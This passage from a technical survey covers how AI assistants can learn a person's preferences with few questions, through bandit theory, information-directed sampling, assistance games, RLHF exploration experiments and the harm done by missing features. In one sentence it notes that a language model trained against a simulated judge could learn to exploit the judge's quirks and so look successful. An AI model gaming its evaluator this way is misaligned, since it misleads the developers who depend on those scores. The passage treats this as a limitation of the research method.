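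The classification covers only finite menus. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020), in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring*, proved that regret on a smooth, curved menu is of order $\sqrt T$ even when good options reveal nothing, provided that some combination of actions reveals the weights. As on the ball, choosing the option that looks best causes a loss proportional only to the square of the error in the estimated weights.

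An AI choosing from a list also needs to ask less when its principal has clear preferences. Baudry and colleagues study options that each have their own unknown weights, and show that regret can grow as slowly as $\log T$ if the best option always leads by at least $\Delta$. The total cost of information is then of order $(cKd/\Delta^2)\log T$ for $K$ options. Halving the gap quadruples this cost, whereas it doubles the usual logarithmic regret when ratings are free.

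### Choosing whom to ask

A booking system for a family or a company may have several people to ask, some of them more reliable than others. Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, model this choice as a *hidden-utility bandit*. In each round the agent does one of two things:

- It pulls an arm, which produces an item at random. The agent sees the item and receives its utility, but never sees the utility.
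- It pays a teacher to compare two items. All teachers share one utility function, and each follows the Bradley–Terry model with a *rationality* $\beta$ that multiplies the difference in utility.

In the main example, a system recommends conferences to a doctoral student who wants relevant papers. Application papers are worth 8 to the student, benchmark papers 5 and theory papers 1. At one conference, four-fifths of the papers are applications and the rest are theory, for an average of 6.6. A second conference has mostly benchmark papers and averages 5.6. If application papers were worth 6 instead of 8, the second conference would be better, by 5.2 to 5.0. The system therefore has to learn how much more the student values application papers than benchmark papers, not just which the student prefers.

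A slightly unreliable professor can be more useful than a perfect one for learning how strong a preference is. A professor with a rationality of 50 almost always prefers the application paper, whether it is worth 8 or 6. One with a rationality of 0.5 prefers it 82 per cent of the time in the first case and 62 per cent in the second, so the AI can infer the size of the difference from how often the professor makes mistakes. Too much noise removes this advantage. The noisy professor in the paper's example has a rationality of 0.01, for which the two figures are 50.7 and 50.2 per cent. The AI would need about 40,000 answers to separate them by two standard errors.

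Freedman and colleagues' method, Active Teacher Selection, keeps a probability distribution over utilities and arms and searches through possible sequences of pulls and questions. In simulations with 20 versions of the conference problem and 1,000 rounds each, it earned more discounted reward and estimated the utilities more accurately than methods that explored at random for 50, 100 or 200 rounds and then committed. But these were weak baselines, because they asked only the professor with a rationality of 0.01. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that choosing the right teacher helps than that choosing when to ask does.

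A second simulation, a vaccine trial with costly tests, shows that the benefit of information may not exceed its cost while the learner is still gathering it. A method that vaccinated at random and never tested earned slightly more on average than Active Teacher Selection, though it never identified the best vaccine.

### The bandit alignment problem

Jeon and Van Roy (2024), in *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, simplified the hidden-utility bandit enough to prove how regret grows with the horizon. Their *bandit alignment problem* has $N$ options, and choosing option $a$ produces outcome 1 with an unknown probability $\phi_a$ and outcome 0 otherwise. The human has an unknown preference $\theta_a$ between 0 and 1 for outcome 1 from that option. The agent's expected reward is

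$$\phi_a\theta_a+(1-\phi_a)(1-\theta_a),$$

which is high when likely outcomes are the ones the human wants. If a hotel is lively on 90 per cent of nights, it is worth 0.74 to a guest whose preference for liveliness is 0.8, and 0.26 to one whose preference is 0.2.

The agent sees outcomes but no rewards. To learn about $\theta_a$, it must use a whole round to ask a question, which has a reward of −1 and gets the answer "yes" with probability $\theta_a$. Each unknown number has a uniform prior on $[0, 1]$, and regret is averaged over this prior rather than measured in the worst case. Unlike in the linear model, answers about one option give no information about another.

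Jeon and Van Roy first show that three familiar approaches have linear regret.

Each time an agent asks a question, it loses at least 1 compared with taking the best option. If it asks at fixed intervals, say once every 100 rounds, it loses at least 100 over 10,000 rounds and at least 10,000 over a million. It keeps asking at this rate even when it has almost nothing left to learn.

With a learning phase of fixed length, the agent takes the most informative action for $\tau$ rounds and then commits to the option that looks best. However large $\tau$ is, the agent has some chance of picking the wrong option, which it then repeats for the rest of the horizon.

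An agent using Thompson sampling never asks a question, because every question has a reward of −1 and no option has a negative expected reward under any draw. Its average estimate of each preference therefore stays at one half. Every option then has an expected reward of one half, whatever its outcomes are, and the agent chooses at random forever. With 16 options, the best one is worth about 0.8 on average, so this agent loses about 0.3 per round. Optimism fails in the same way, because no amount of uncertainty makes a question look better than the best option.

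### Weighing loss against information

*Information-directed sampling*, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced in 2014, can choose an action that is certainly not the best if it reveals enough. In each round it looks for the probabilities of taking each action that minimise the *information ratio*,

$$\frac{(\text{expected loss in this round})^2}{\text{expected information from this round}} .$$

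Information here means the expected reduction in uncertainty about the unknowns. The best solution never needs to mix more than two actions.

The travel assistant shows how the rule works. Suppose the train that looks best has an expected loss of $a$, because it may not be the best, and its booking reveals nothing. The assistant can add a question that costs $c$ and yields information $I$. If it asks with probability $p$, the ratio is $(a+pc)^2/(pI)$, which is smallest at

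$$p=\frac ac$$

as long as $a$ is below $c$. With an expected loss of 0.02 and a price of 0.1, the assistant asks on one morning in five. Once the expected loss has fallen to 0.001, it asks on one morning in a hundred. If several questions are available, the rule selects the one with the most information per unit of price.

The horizon does not appear in this formula, so the assistant needn't know how long the traveller will keep using it. In the approximation for a round menu, the total loss is $2d\sqrt{cT}$, about 40 per cent more than for a plan made with the horizon known. But the assistant may still ask a question before the last trip, when the answer is useless.

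For the bandit alignment problem, Jeon and Van Roy proved that the regret of information-directed sampling is at most

$$\sqrt{33\ln(4T)}\;|\mathcal A|^{3/4}\,T^{3/4},$$

where $|\mathcal A|$ counts options and questions together. This is sublinear, but the guarantee is weak in practice. With 16 options and 16 questions, it beats choosing at random only after about four trillion rounds.

The simulations are more encouraging. Jeon and Van Roy averaged results over ten random problems with 16 options. They compared information-directed sampling with agents that commit to an option after a learning phase of 3,200 or 16,000 rounds, enough to try every action 100 or 500 times. Even after these phases, the agents sometimes chose the wrong option, and their regret returned to linear growth. The regret of information-directed sampling eventually grew roughly as $\sqrt T$, which Jeon and Van Roy conjecture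 is its true rate.

That conjecture doesn't contradict the lower bound of order $T^{2/3}$, which is for the worst-case principal. Jeon and Van Roy average over principals, few of whom have two nearly tied favourites.

### A learning phase that grows with the horizon

Jeon and Van Roy present their results as a warning about current practice, in which developers train a model on human feedback and then deploy it without asking further questions. The theorem counts against explore-then-commit only when the learning phase stays the same length as the horizon grows. With a fixed list and a price of 1 per question, 630 questions are about right for 10,000 decisions. If the assistant asks only that many and makes a million decisions, its regret is about 127,000, compared with about 41,000 if it asks 13,600.

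Asking first and then stopping can even be the best plan. Krueger and colleagues argue that, when the horizon is known, an assistant that doesn't ask today will have the same information tomorrow but one fewer decision left to improve, so a question will be worth less then. Schur, Lago and Fiez (2026), in *The Price of Knowledge*, proved that a learner with costly observations loses nothing by considering only plans that ask questions in a first phase and none afterwards.

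The argument assumes that no new kinds of options appear and that the person's preferences don't change. If either happens, a question that wasn't worth asking before may become worth asking. An assistant with no known end date must also keep asking, but less and less often. On a round menu with ten features and a price of 0.1, it could keep its total number of questions near $d\sqrt{t/(2c)}$ after $t$ decisions. Around the 10,000th decision, it would be asking before about one decision in nine, and around the millionth, before about one in 89. Jeon and Van Roy identified the fault as a learning schedule that ignores how many decisions depend on the answers.

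### Which question to ask

An AI can ask the question that reveals the most about the weights. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues choose the comparison whose answer should eliminate the largest volume of plausible weights. Alternatively, the AI can ask the question that most reduces the loss from later decisions.

The two rules disagree when the assistant is most uncertain about something that doesn't affect its choices. Suppose it books only trams, none of which has a luggage limit, and its estimate of the weight on luggage has a standard deviation of 1. Each morning it chooses between a fast tram worth 0.5 and a comfortable one worth an estimated 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.3. If the noise in the person's answers has variance 1, a question about luggage yields about eight times as much information as one about comfort,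 but its answer can't change any booking. An answer about comfort improves each later booking by 0.005 on average, so at a price of 0.1 the question is worth asking if at least 20 mornings remain.

Krueger and colleagues built a test environment to illustrate the same point. Their agent walks down a long corridor that forks at the end, and only the two final states are worth asking about, because the agent can't avoid the others.

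Several methods direct questions towards decisions without calculating their full value:

- Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, compare two options that are each best under one plausible set of weights and poor under the other.
- Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, ask what best separates plans that might still be the best.
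- Kirschner and colleagues' 2023 paper finds the two plausible sets of weights that disagree most about the remaining contenders, and measures information only along the difference between them. This version keeps the same worst-case guarantees up to constants.
- Stanford's course materials describe a rule that offers the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. If answers contain no noise, this is also the best pair for improving a decision made straight after the answer.

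Krueger and colleagues also describe a problem with valuing questions one at a time. A single noisy answer rarely changes which option looks best, so its immediate value can be almost zero even when a series of answers would be valuable. Suppose the comfortable tram is behind by 0.1 and the assistant's standard deviation is also 0.1. One answer moves the estimate by about 0.01 and practically never changes the booking, so an assistant that evaluates only the next question never asks it. Yet a hundred answers, at a total price of 10, would improve later bookings by about 25 over 10,000 mornings.

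As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues estimate how many questions it would take to change the current choice, then compare the total price of those questions with the expected loss from committing now. In simulations, this method never quite beat the best rival at a given price, but its performance held up better than the others' when the price changed.

If the tram assistant will soon book flights, it has a reason to ask about luggage. A designer who knows roughly which decisions are coming can include them in the expected loss, which is better than treating every weight as equally important.

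### When the principal teaches

In all of these methods, the principal's role is to answer questions. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning*, by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives the principal a strategy too. It describes a game in which a robot and its human principal share a reward that only the human knows at first. A solution is a pair of strategies that together maximize this reward. Asking needs no special rule, because a question is one of the robot's possible moves and the shared reward accounts for the human's time. The robot asks when the answer should improve later actions enough to justify the interruption.

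The human also has a reason to act informatively. Suppose a traveller books one trip and the assistant then books 99. The traveller puts weight $w$ on speed and $1-w$ on comfort, and the assistant considers every $w$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The first menu has a fast train, which scores (1, 0) on speed and comfort, a comfortable train (0, 1) and a balanced train (0.5, 0.5). On later menus the balanced train improves to (0.6, 0.6).

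A traveller with $w=0.55$ would ordinarily take the fast train first. The assistant would conclude that $w$ lies between 0.5 and 1 and book fast trains for the 99 later trips, where a fast train is worth 0.55 to the traveller and a balanced one 0.6. By taking the balanced train first, the traveller loses 0.05 on that trip but signals middling weights. If the assistant understands the signal, the traveller gains 0.05 on each later trip.

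This works only if each side knows how the other behaves. An assistant that expects teaching assumes that a traveller with $w$ below about 0.6 would have taken the balanced train, so when it sees the fast train, it has no reason to ask anything. If the traveller wasn't teaching, that assumption is unjustified. An assistant that assumed the traveller was simply choosing the train they preferred would expect to gain almost 1 in total from learning the exact weight, so it would ask despite the 0.1 penalty.

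Jeon and Van Roy make two objections to the game. First, it assumes that the human and the robot both know how the environment works, but a real assistant has to learn about hotels and trains as well as about the traveller. Second, formulating it as a planning problem with hidden information leads researchers towards planning algorithms that practitioners rarely use, even for simple bandits, because the algorithms don't scale.

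The objection about the environment is correct for the original model but doesn't rule out the approach. A designer can add unknown facts about the world to the hidden information, as Freedman and colleagues did with the contents of each conference. They also made planning easier by fixing how teachers answer, which removes the teaching strategy from the problem. Their experiments used three types of paper and three conferences, so they give little evidence about how well the approach scales.

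Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence on scale in *AssistanceZero*. They trained a Minecraft building assistant that had to infer which of more than $10^{400}$ possible structures its user wanted. The assistant combined search with a neural network that predicted the user's actions and rewards, and it reduced the number of actions that human participants needed to finish their buildings. Planning in assistance games is therefore possible well beyond toy problems, though the paper gives no regret bound.

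The bandit model is enough for a traveller who simply answers when asked, and it has the clearer guarantees. The game is worth its extra difficulty when people adapt their answers to what they expect the assistant to do with them. A traveller might, for example, exaggerate a dislike of night buses so that the assistant never books one again.

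## How many questions language-model systems need in experiments

Chatbot users differ in the answers they prefer. Developers usually pool many people's comparisons of answers, train a single *reward model* to score answers, and then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. This procedure, called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), can fail when users' tastes conflict. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) notes that if one user prefers formal answers and another prefers casual ones, a pooled model gives both styles about the same score and satisfies neither user.

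### Personal weights from a few comparisons

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) instead models each user's utility as a linear function of features of the answers. Its system, PReF, learns both the features and each user's weights.

PReF learns the features from other users' preferences. The training data form a table with one row per user and one column per pair of answers, and each cell records which answer that user preferred. PReF factorises this table to get a first estimate of the weights and features, then trains a neural network to compute the features from text. This requires many users to have judged the same pairs, which is true of few existing datasets, so most of the experiments used language models to simulate users.

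For a new user, PReF keeps the features fixed and estimates only the weights. Its design matrix gives less weight to comparisons in which one answer is the clear favourite. PReF finds the least-tested direction and generates two answers that differ along it. In simulation, 15 comparisons chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. Another simulation had 84 users, each with two stylistic traits, such as a liking for concise answers. The personalised answers beat those of the original model 77 per cent of the time after five comparisons, 83 per cent after ten and 85 per cent after twenty.

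Such a small number of comparisons is enough only because there are few features. Performance hardly improved beyond six features when each user gave 40 answers. Suppose the weights have length one and each comparison is as informative as one rating with noise of variance one. By the earlier approximation for a round menu, fifteen comparisons then achieve about 54 per cent of the possible gain with six features, but only 4 per cent with a hundred. PReF can work with six features because earlier users supplied the data needed to find them.

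Later systems get their features in other ways. *FaST* (2025) learns a user's weights over a set of discovered features by having the user pick one answer from several. *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) assumes known features and focuses on choosing the questions. *The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses 16 to 29 standard measures of quality as features. It trains one version of a language model on each measure, then blends the versions in proportion to the user's estimated weights.

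Language models also simulated the users in the main tests by Shen and colleagues. Ten comparisons were enough to improve on an equal blend in all three tasks. After 100 comparisons, the personalised blend won 92 per cent of decided contests for radiology summaries, 77 per cent for image captions and 64 per cent for stories. These counts somewhat understate how many questions a person would have to answer, because the experiment discarded any comparison in which the simulated user's choice changed when the two outputs were shown in the opposite order.

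The method also gives an uncertainty interval for each weight. In a separate simulation, the intervals after 10 or 25 comparisons were about as wide as those based on no answers. As in the bandit theory, a system can begin to choose better for someone while its estimates of that person's weights are still very uncertain.

### Tests with real people

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, each of whom compared pairs of answers to 30 prompts. PReF learned a volunteer's weights from the first 15 comparisons. In the other 15, volunteers preferred its personalised answers to the default answers of GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 77 per cent). Features derived from simulated users were therefore at least somewhat useful for real ones.

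However, the volunteers never saw answers personalised for someone else. If nearly all of them wanted, say, shorter answers than GPT-4o gives by default, PReF could have won just as often without learning any differences between them.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, tested for such differences directly. They split each user's weights into a part shared by everyone and a personal deviation, and fitted both to real people's choices. The data came from 1,029 people in the PRISM dataset and 200 in Community Alignment, who made a median of 225 comparisons each. In both datasets, a person's own weights predicted that person's choices no better than another person's weights did.

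On Community Alignment, removing all the personal deviations changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The researchers then learned a deviation for each of 60 new users. With five comparisons, the predictions were 1.2 points worse than those from the shared weights alone, and even 50 comparisons didn't make them better.

The method can detect strong differences. When Eldagla and colleagues assigned opposite preferences to two groups of PRISM users, its accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent. But it could miss weaker differences, or differences that its features don't capture. PReF had also done well on PRISM, beating a pooled reward model by about ten points, but that experiment included extra judgements from language models simulating the participants. The simulated participants may have disagreed with one another more consistently than the real ones did.

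A formatting error exaggerated the evidence for an earlier system, LoRe. Its software left brackets and quotation marks around only the rejected answers, so a model could identify the preferred answer from the punctuation. After Eldagla and colleagues corrected the error, accuracy fell from about 98 to 59 per cent.

When people are alike, asking a few questions can do harm, because weights estimated from a few answers can be less accurate than the shared weights. Suppose there are eight features, and each person's weights differ from the shared ones with a standard deviation of 0.3. If $m$ answers test the features evenly, with the same noise as before, the estimate of each personal weight has variance $8/m$. The estimate is more accurate than the shared weight only when $8/m < 0.3^2 = 0.09$, which takes at least 89 answers.

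A better method starts from the shared weights and moves towards the personal estimate as the user answers more questions. After five answers, it should move only about 5 per cent of the way. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) applies this method to image generation and recommends it especially for users who have made few comparisons. An assistant with a good estimate of what most people want can therefore skip many personal questions, unless its user has unusual tastes.

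### Training on pooled preferences

Pooled training needs far more comparisons, and developers can choose which pairs of answers to show the people who judge them. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Vikranth Dwaracherla and colleagues, 2024) used the reward model's uncertainty to choose the pairs but left the language model unchanged. In the same year, Kaixuan Ji and colleagues published a method for training with active queries, and Zichen Liu and colleagues applied Thompson sampling. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) puts the savings reported in this earlier work at a factor of two to five.

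They obtained a larger saving at Google DeepMind with a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model. For each prompt, the model writes 16 answers. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts which answer in each pair would be chosen, and the system requests a choice on the pair for which the networks' predictions differ most. It updates both the reward model and the language model after every 64 choices. With fewer than 20,000 choices, the system matched a conventional one trained on 200,000.

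Better questions account for only part of this tenfold reduction. The conventional system collected all its comparisons from the original model before training began, whereas the new one kept collecting them from the model as it improved. A version that also collected comparisons during training, but picked its pairs at random, still clearly beat the conventional system.

Asghari and colleagues also project that the new system would do as well with one million choices as a conventional system would with a billion. That thousandfold difference comes from extending two fitted curves far beyond the data. It implies that each tenfold increase in choices for the new system improves it as much as a roughly 150-fold increase improves the conventional one, and the experiment covers too small a range to establish that.

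### When optimism picks useless comparisons

Some RLHF methods explore by optimism. In a linear bandit with ratings, trying an uncertain option makes it less uncertain, which corrects excess optimism. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) proves that this correction can fail when the feedback is comparisons.

Suppose answer A is worth 1 and the only other possible answers, B and C, are worth nothing. The method gives a bonus to any answer whose advantage over a fixed benchmark is uncertain, then draws both answers for the next comparison from the updated model. In the simplest case, the benchmark is A.

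1. The first comparison happens to be between B and C, or shows one of them twice.
2. The method still doesn't know how B and C compare with A, so both get a large bonus.
3. The updated model now almost never produces A.
4. The next comparison is again between B and C, which reveals nothing about A.

With probability at least 16 per cent, the method loses at least 0.5 in every round after the first, up to round $\tfrac12e^{r_{\max}/\beta}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward the method considers possible and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model. If $r_{\max}=1$ and $\beta=0.02$, a value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, this period of losses lasts more than $10^{21}$ rounds.

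Always comparing a new answer with one from the original model doesn't solve the problem. If the original model nearly always gives terrible answers, the comparisons are too lopsided to show which of two good answers is better. Li and Yan proved that this method can also cause a steady loss over an exponentially long horizon.

The remedy is to compare an answer from the current model with one from the previous version, and to update the benchmark along with the model. Regret is then of order $T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$, which is close to $\sqrt T$ when $\beta$ is small. It no longer depends exponentially on the size of the rewards. The theorem treats each answer as a separate option, with no prompts or shared features. With ten answers, rewards up to 10 and no penalty, the bound is about $2{,}000\sqrt T$, ignoring constants and logarithms, and becomes informative only after 40,000 comparisons.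 A real language model has far more than ten possible answers.

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the design matrix in RLHF. Its method, DEPO, represents each answer by 512 numbers derived from the language model's internal activity. DEPO computes the matrix and the usual uncertainty bonus from the differences between the numbers for compared answers.

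They prove a regret bound whose exploration term is of order $\sqrt{dT/\gamma}$ for large $T$, if every direction receives at least $\gamma$ information per round on average. They present this as a possible improvement on the usual $d\sqrt T$, but under their assumptions the new term is never smaller, apart from constants and logarithms. This is because they assume that no difference vector is longer than one, so the information per round, summed over the $d$ directions, is at most one, and $\gamma$ can't exceed $1/d$.

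DEPO trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. Its comparisons covered more directions than those of rival methods. On prompts like those used in training, the resulting model beat the starting model 74.1 per cent of the time, compared with 72.5 per cent for a standard method without a bonus. On general prompts, it won 92.8 per cent of the time, compared with 91.2 per cent for the standard method. These small gains are consistent with the tenfold saving at Google DeepMind, because once progress is slow, a gain of a point or two can take many comparisons.

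Zhang and colleagues also varied how DEPO draws its pairs. Drawing both answers from the current model gave better results than drawing one from the previous version and one from the original. This fits the warning about comparisons with a poor original model. The same procedure fails in the example with A, B and C, but its better results here suggest that such failures may be rare in practice, at least over three rounds.

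In both of these training experiments, a program supplied the preferences, answered the questions and scored the results, so a language model that had learned to exploit the program's quirks would have looked successful. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the simulated judge followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the results couldn't show how well the method works with people who don't follow it. The simulated judges also had fixed preferences and never tired of answering. The recorded human choices in PRISM and Community Alignment avoid some of these problems, but researchers can't use them to test questions that nobody asked at the time.

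### How often assistants ask, and whether it helps

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) scored language models on whether they asked clarifying questions, when needed, before acting on a request. The average score was 24 per cent. Twelve older models scored below 10 per cent, while the newest at the time, including GPT-5, scored between 62 and 81 per cent.

The software that runs a model as an agent also has a large effect on how often the agent asks for clarification. *AM-Bench* (2026) gave agents tasks with missing or ambiguous information. The agents asked for clarification in 26.6 per cent of cases under one program, NullClaw, and in 8.5 to 10.7 per cent under the others. The rate varied about twice as much between programs as between models.

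Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 500,000 sessions of everyday use of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It should ask more on harder tasks if they leave more to find out, but Anthropic notes that some of the questions may be unnecessary or badly timed.

The evidence that asking helps is less direct. *AM-Bench* estimates that clarification would mainly help agents complete their tasks, and would do less to stop them breaking constraints. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 100 software projects based on real freelance jobs. Each model questioned a simulated client, then built the software without further help. The best, GPT-6 Astra, completed 67 projects. Models that understood the client's requirements better also completed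 more projects (a correlation of 0.89). But a more capable model would probably do better at both even if asking made no difference.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, ran a controlled experiment with 180 people on everyday decisions such as planning a trip to New York. Half answered two clarifying questions before each recommendation, and the recommendation followed their answers. The other half got each recommendation straight away. Two of the three recommendations each person saw broke a stated requirement, such as a one-week deadline.

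| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Flawed recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied, and they may have accepted more of the correct recommendations because those suited them better. But they also checked less carefully. They accepted 60 per cent of flaws in parts of the plan that a question had covered, compared with 43 per cent of flaws elsewhere.

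For an assistant that learns from corrections, this is another drawback of asking questions. An answer tells the assistant about one preference, but the person may then be less likely to correct its other mistakes. Counting only the person's time therefore underestimates the downside of each question.

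## When the features leave out what the person cares about

An assistant can ask a traveller hundreds of questions about price, speed and number of changes without finding out that the traveller mainly wants a quiet carriage. If quietness isn't among the assistant's features, no choice of weights can express that wish. The bounds for linear bandits assume that the features leave nothing out, and Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2025) remark in *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* that this assumption never holds in practice.

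To measure the misfit, write the utility of an option as

$$u(x)=x^\top\theta+\Delta(x),\qquad |\Delta(x)|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every option } x .$$

The *misspecification* $\varepsilon$ is the largest gap between true utility and the best linear function of the assistant's features. Some of the gap may arise because utility isn't linear in a feature, for example if the tenth hour of a journey is worse than the first. The rest comes from features the assistant lacks, such as quietness. Repeated ratings average out the noise but not the gap $\Delta(x)$, which is the same every time the traveller takes $x$.

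### A loss that grows with every round

Suppose the assistant chooses each morning between two new trains with identical measured features, and only one has a quiet carriage, which is worth 0.1 to the traveller. The best prediction for both trains is the midpoint of their values, which is off by 0.05, so $\varepsilon=0.05$. The assistant picks the wrong train half the time and loses 0.05 per decision on average, however long it has been learning. So a loss of order $\varepsilon T$ over $T$ decisions is unavoidable in general.

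The loss can be larger because the assistant predicts an option's utility from its ratings of other options. Suppose it has tested each of ten features separately, and now considers an option with every feature at $1/\sqrt{10}$. Its prediction is the sum of the ten average ratings, each multiplied by $1/\sqrt{10}$. If each average is too high by 0.05, the prediction is too high by $10\times0.05/\sqrt{10}\approx0.16$, which is $\varepsilon\sqrt d$. Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz (2019), in *Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL*, proved that a careful choice of tests limits the damage to this order. Up to logarithms, the regret on large menus is then at most of order

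$$d\sqrt T+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T .$$

The table evaluates both terms for ten features and $\varepsilon=0.05$, omitting constants and logarithms. Its last column gives the loss from the look-alike trains.

| Decisions | Learning, $d\sqrt T$ | Misfit, $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,T$ | Look-alike trains, $\varepsilon T$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 316 | 158 | 50 |
| 4,000 | 632 | 632 | 200 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,581 | 500 |
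| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 158,000 | 50,000 |

The misfit term becomes larger than the learning term after $d/\varepsilon^2=4{,}000$ decisions, or 13 months at ten a day. If the misfit adds only $\varepsilon$ to the loss per round, this happens after 40,000 decisions. From then on, most of the loss comes from the misfit, and more probing with the same features can't remove it.

Whether the factor $\sqrt d$ is unavoidable depends on the menu. Lattimore and colleagues adapted a construction by Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* It has $K$ options whose feature vectors are almost at right angles to one another. One option is worth $\delta$ and the rest are worth nothing. A linear function that points at the good option predicts its value correctly and gives the others values close to zero, so the misfit is small.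 But no rating of a worthless option reveals where the good one is, and the assistant has to search the list. For some such menu, every method can face utilities for which its regret is at least

$$\varepsilon\,\min\Big(T,\frac{K-1}{2}\Big)\sqrt{\frac{d-1}{8\ln K}} .$$

This bound applies only when the list of options is about as long as the horizon. With 20,000 options, it exceeds $\varepsilon$ per round only if there are more than 80 features. With ten features, the guaranteed loss is about a third of $\varepsilon$ per round, which is less than the loss from the look-alike trains. For the travel assistant, 1,581 is therefore a pessimistic estimate.

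If the list of options is short and fixed, the assistant can ignore the features and learn about each option separately. Its regret is then of order $\sqrt{KT}$, or about 450 for twenty trains, with no misfit term. Features are useful when the list is long or keeps changing, but in those cases the assistant can't check every prediction.

Ghosh, Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017) proved in *Misspecified Linear Bandits* that any method with regret of order $d\sqrt T$ on every truly linear problem must have linear regret on some problem where a single option departs from the linear model. Their proof uses a list of about $\sqrt T$ options. To keep its regret low when the linear model holds, the method can try at least one of the poor options only a few times, however long the horizon. If that option is actually the best, for a reason the features leave out, those few ratings often aren't enough to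 reveal it.

Misfit does less harm in ordinary prediction. If a model is tested on new cases drawn from the same source as its data, its average squared error after $n$ observations is of order $d/n+\varepsilon^2$, and the misfit term has no factor of $d$. An assistant, however, chooses the option with the highest prediction, so it tends to choose options that the model overrates. Du and colleagues found that misfit can do even more harm in sequences of $H$ decisions where each choice affects the next. With $d$ features, an approximation error of order $\sqrt{H/d}$ can force the learner to try a number of sequences that grows exponentially with $H$, even if it knows where every choice leads.

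### When a large misfit does little harm

Recent work asks which misfits actually change the assistant's choices. Liu and colleagues replace the uniform limit $\varepsilon$ with a condition that is strict near the best option and loose elsewhere:

$$|\Delta(x)|\;\le\;\rho\,\big(u(x^*)-u(x)\big).$$

They proved that regret is again of order $\sqrt T$ if $\rho$ is at most of order $1/\sqrt d$, which is about 0.3 for ten features. With $\rho$ at 0.3, the model could misjudge an option that is worse than the best by 1 by up to 0.3, but an option that is worse by 0.1 by only 0.03. The misfit can then cause only a fraction of the total regret, so its contribution can't accumulate separately. The look-alike trains violate this condition because it allows no error for the best option, and the model underrates the better train by 0.05.

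*Bad Values but Good Behavior* (Banerjee and Gopalan, 2026) identifies broader conditions under which standard methods, including the optimistic algorithm, have sublinear regret however large $\varepsilon$ is. This may explain why crude models often choose well in practice. But whether the conditions hold depends on the true utilities, so an assistant can't confirm them from its features alone.

Amplification also depends on how a designer writes the features. Maran and Szepesvári, in *Beyond Least Squares* (2025), traced it to the *Lebesgue constant*, the largest factor by which a fitting procedure can magnify a misfit. This factor grows in proportion to $d$ if the features are powers of one quantity, such as travel time, its square and its cube. A designer who adds such powers to capture diminishing returns may therefore amplify whatever misfit remains. Maran and Szepesvári's method adds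 auxiliary features and keeps the factor below a constant in this case.

### How a missing feature hides in the others

Suppose a traveller has a weight of −0.2 on a dear ticket and 0.6 on a quiet carriage, and the assistant records only the price. For years the traveller has booked trains personally and has usually paid more only to get quiet. In the record, 90 per cent of the dear trains were quiet and 10 per cent of the cheap ones. The assistant fits a weight on price of

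$$-0.2+0.6\times(0.9-0.1)=0.28 ,$$

and concludes that this traveller likes expensive tickets. More of the same data only makes it more confident. With 10,000 ratings, half of them for dear trains, the standard error is about 0.02.

The assistant now takes over the bookings and chooses expensive trains whether or not they are quiet, which breaks the correlation between price and quietness that it relied on. On the full timetable, 20 per cent of trains are quiet at either price. An expensive ticket is therefore worth 0.2 less than a cheap one on average, although the assistant expected it to be worth 0.28 more.

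New ratings will eventually move the weight on price towards its true value of −0.2, but the assistant's advice can still be poor. If it is offered an expensive, quiet train worth 0.4 and a cheap, noisy one worth 0, it now picks the cheap one, whereas the wrong weight would have led it to the better train. The design matrix can show that the assistant has hardly tested a known feature, but it can't show this problem because it has no entry for quietness.

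A small misfit can reverse weights too, if the early menus offered only options with weak features. In an example by Lattimore and colleagues, the true weights are 0.5 and −0.5, and each early option has one feature at strength $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the first option should be worth 0.025, but a misfit of −0.05 makes it worth −0.025. The second should be worth −0.025, but a misfit of 0.05 makes it worth 0.025. The assistant therefore learns both weights with the wrong sign. Later it can choose between doing nothing, worth 0, and an option with features (2, 1), which is truly worth 0.5. It estimates this option at −0.5 and rejects it, losing ten times $\varepsilon$ in each round. Over a long enough horizon, the standard optimistic algorithm also makes this mistake, because its bonus shrinks as if the model were exact. A larger bonus that allows for accumulated misfit prevents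 the failure, but the designer has to know the size of the misfit, $\varepsilon$, to set it.

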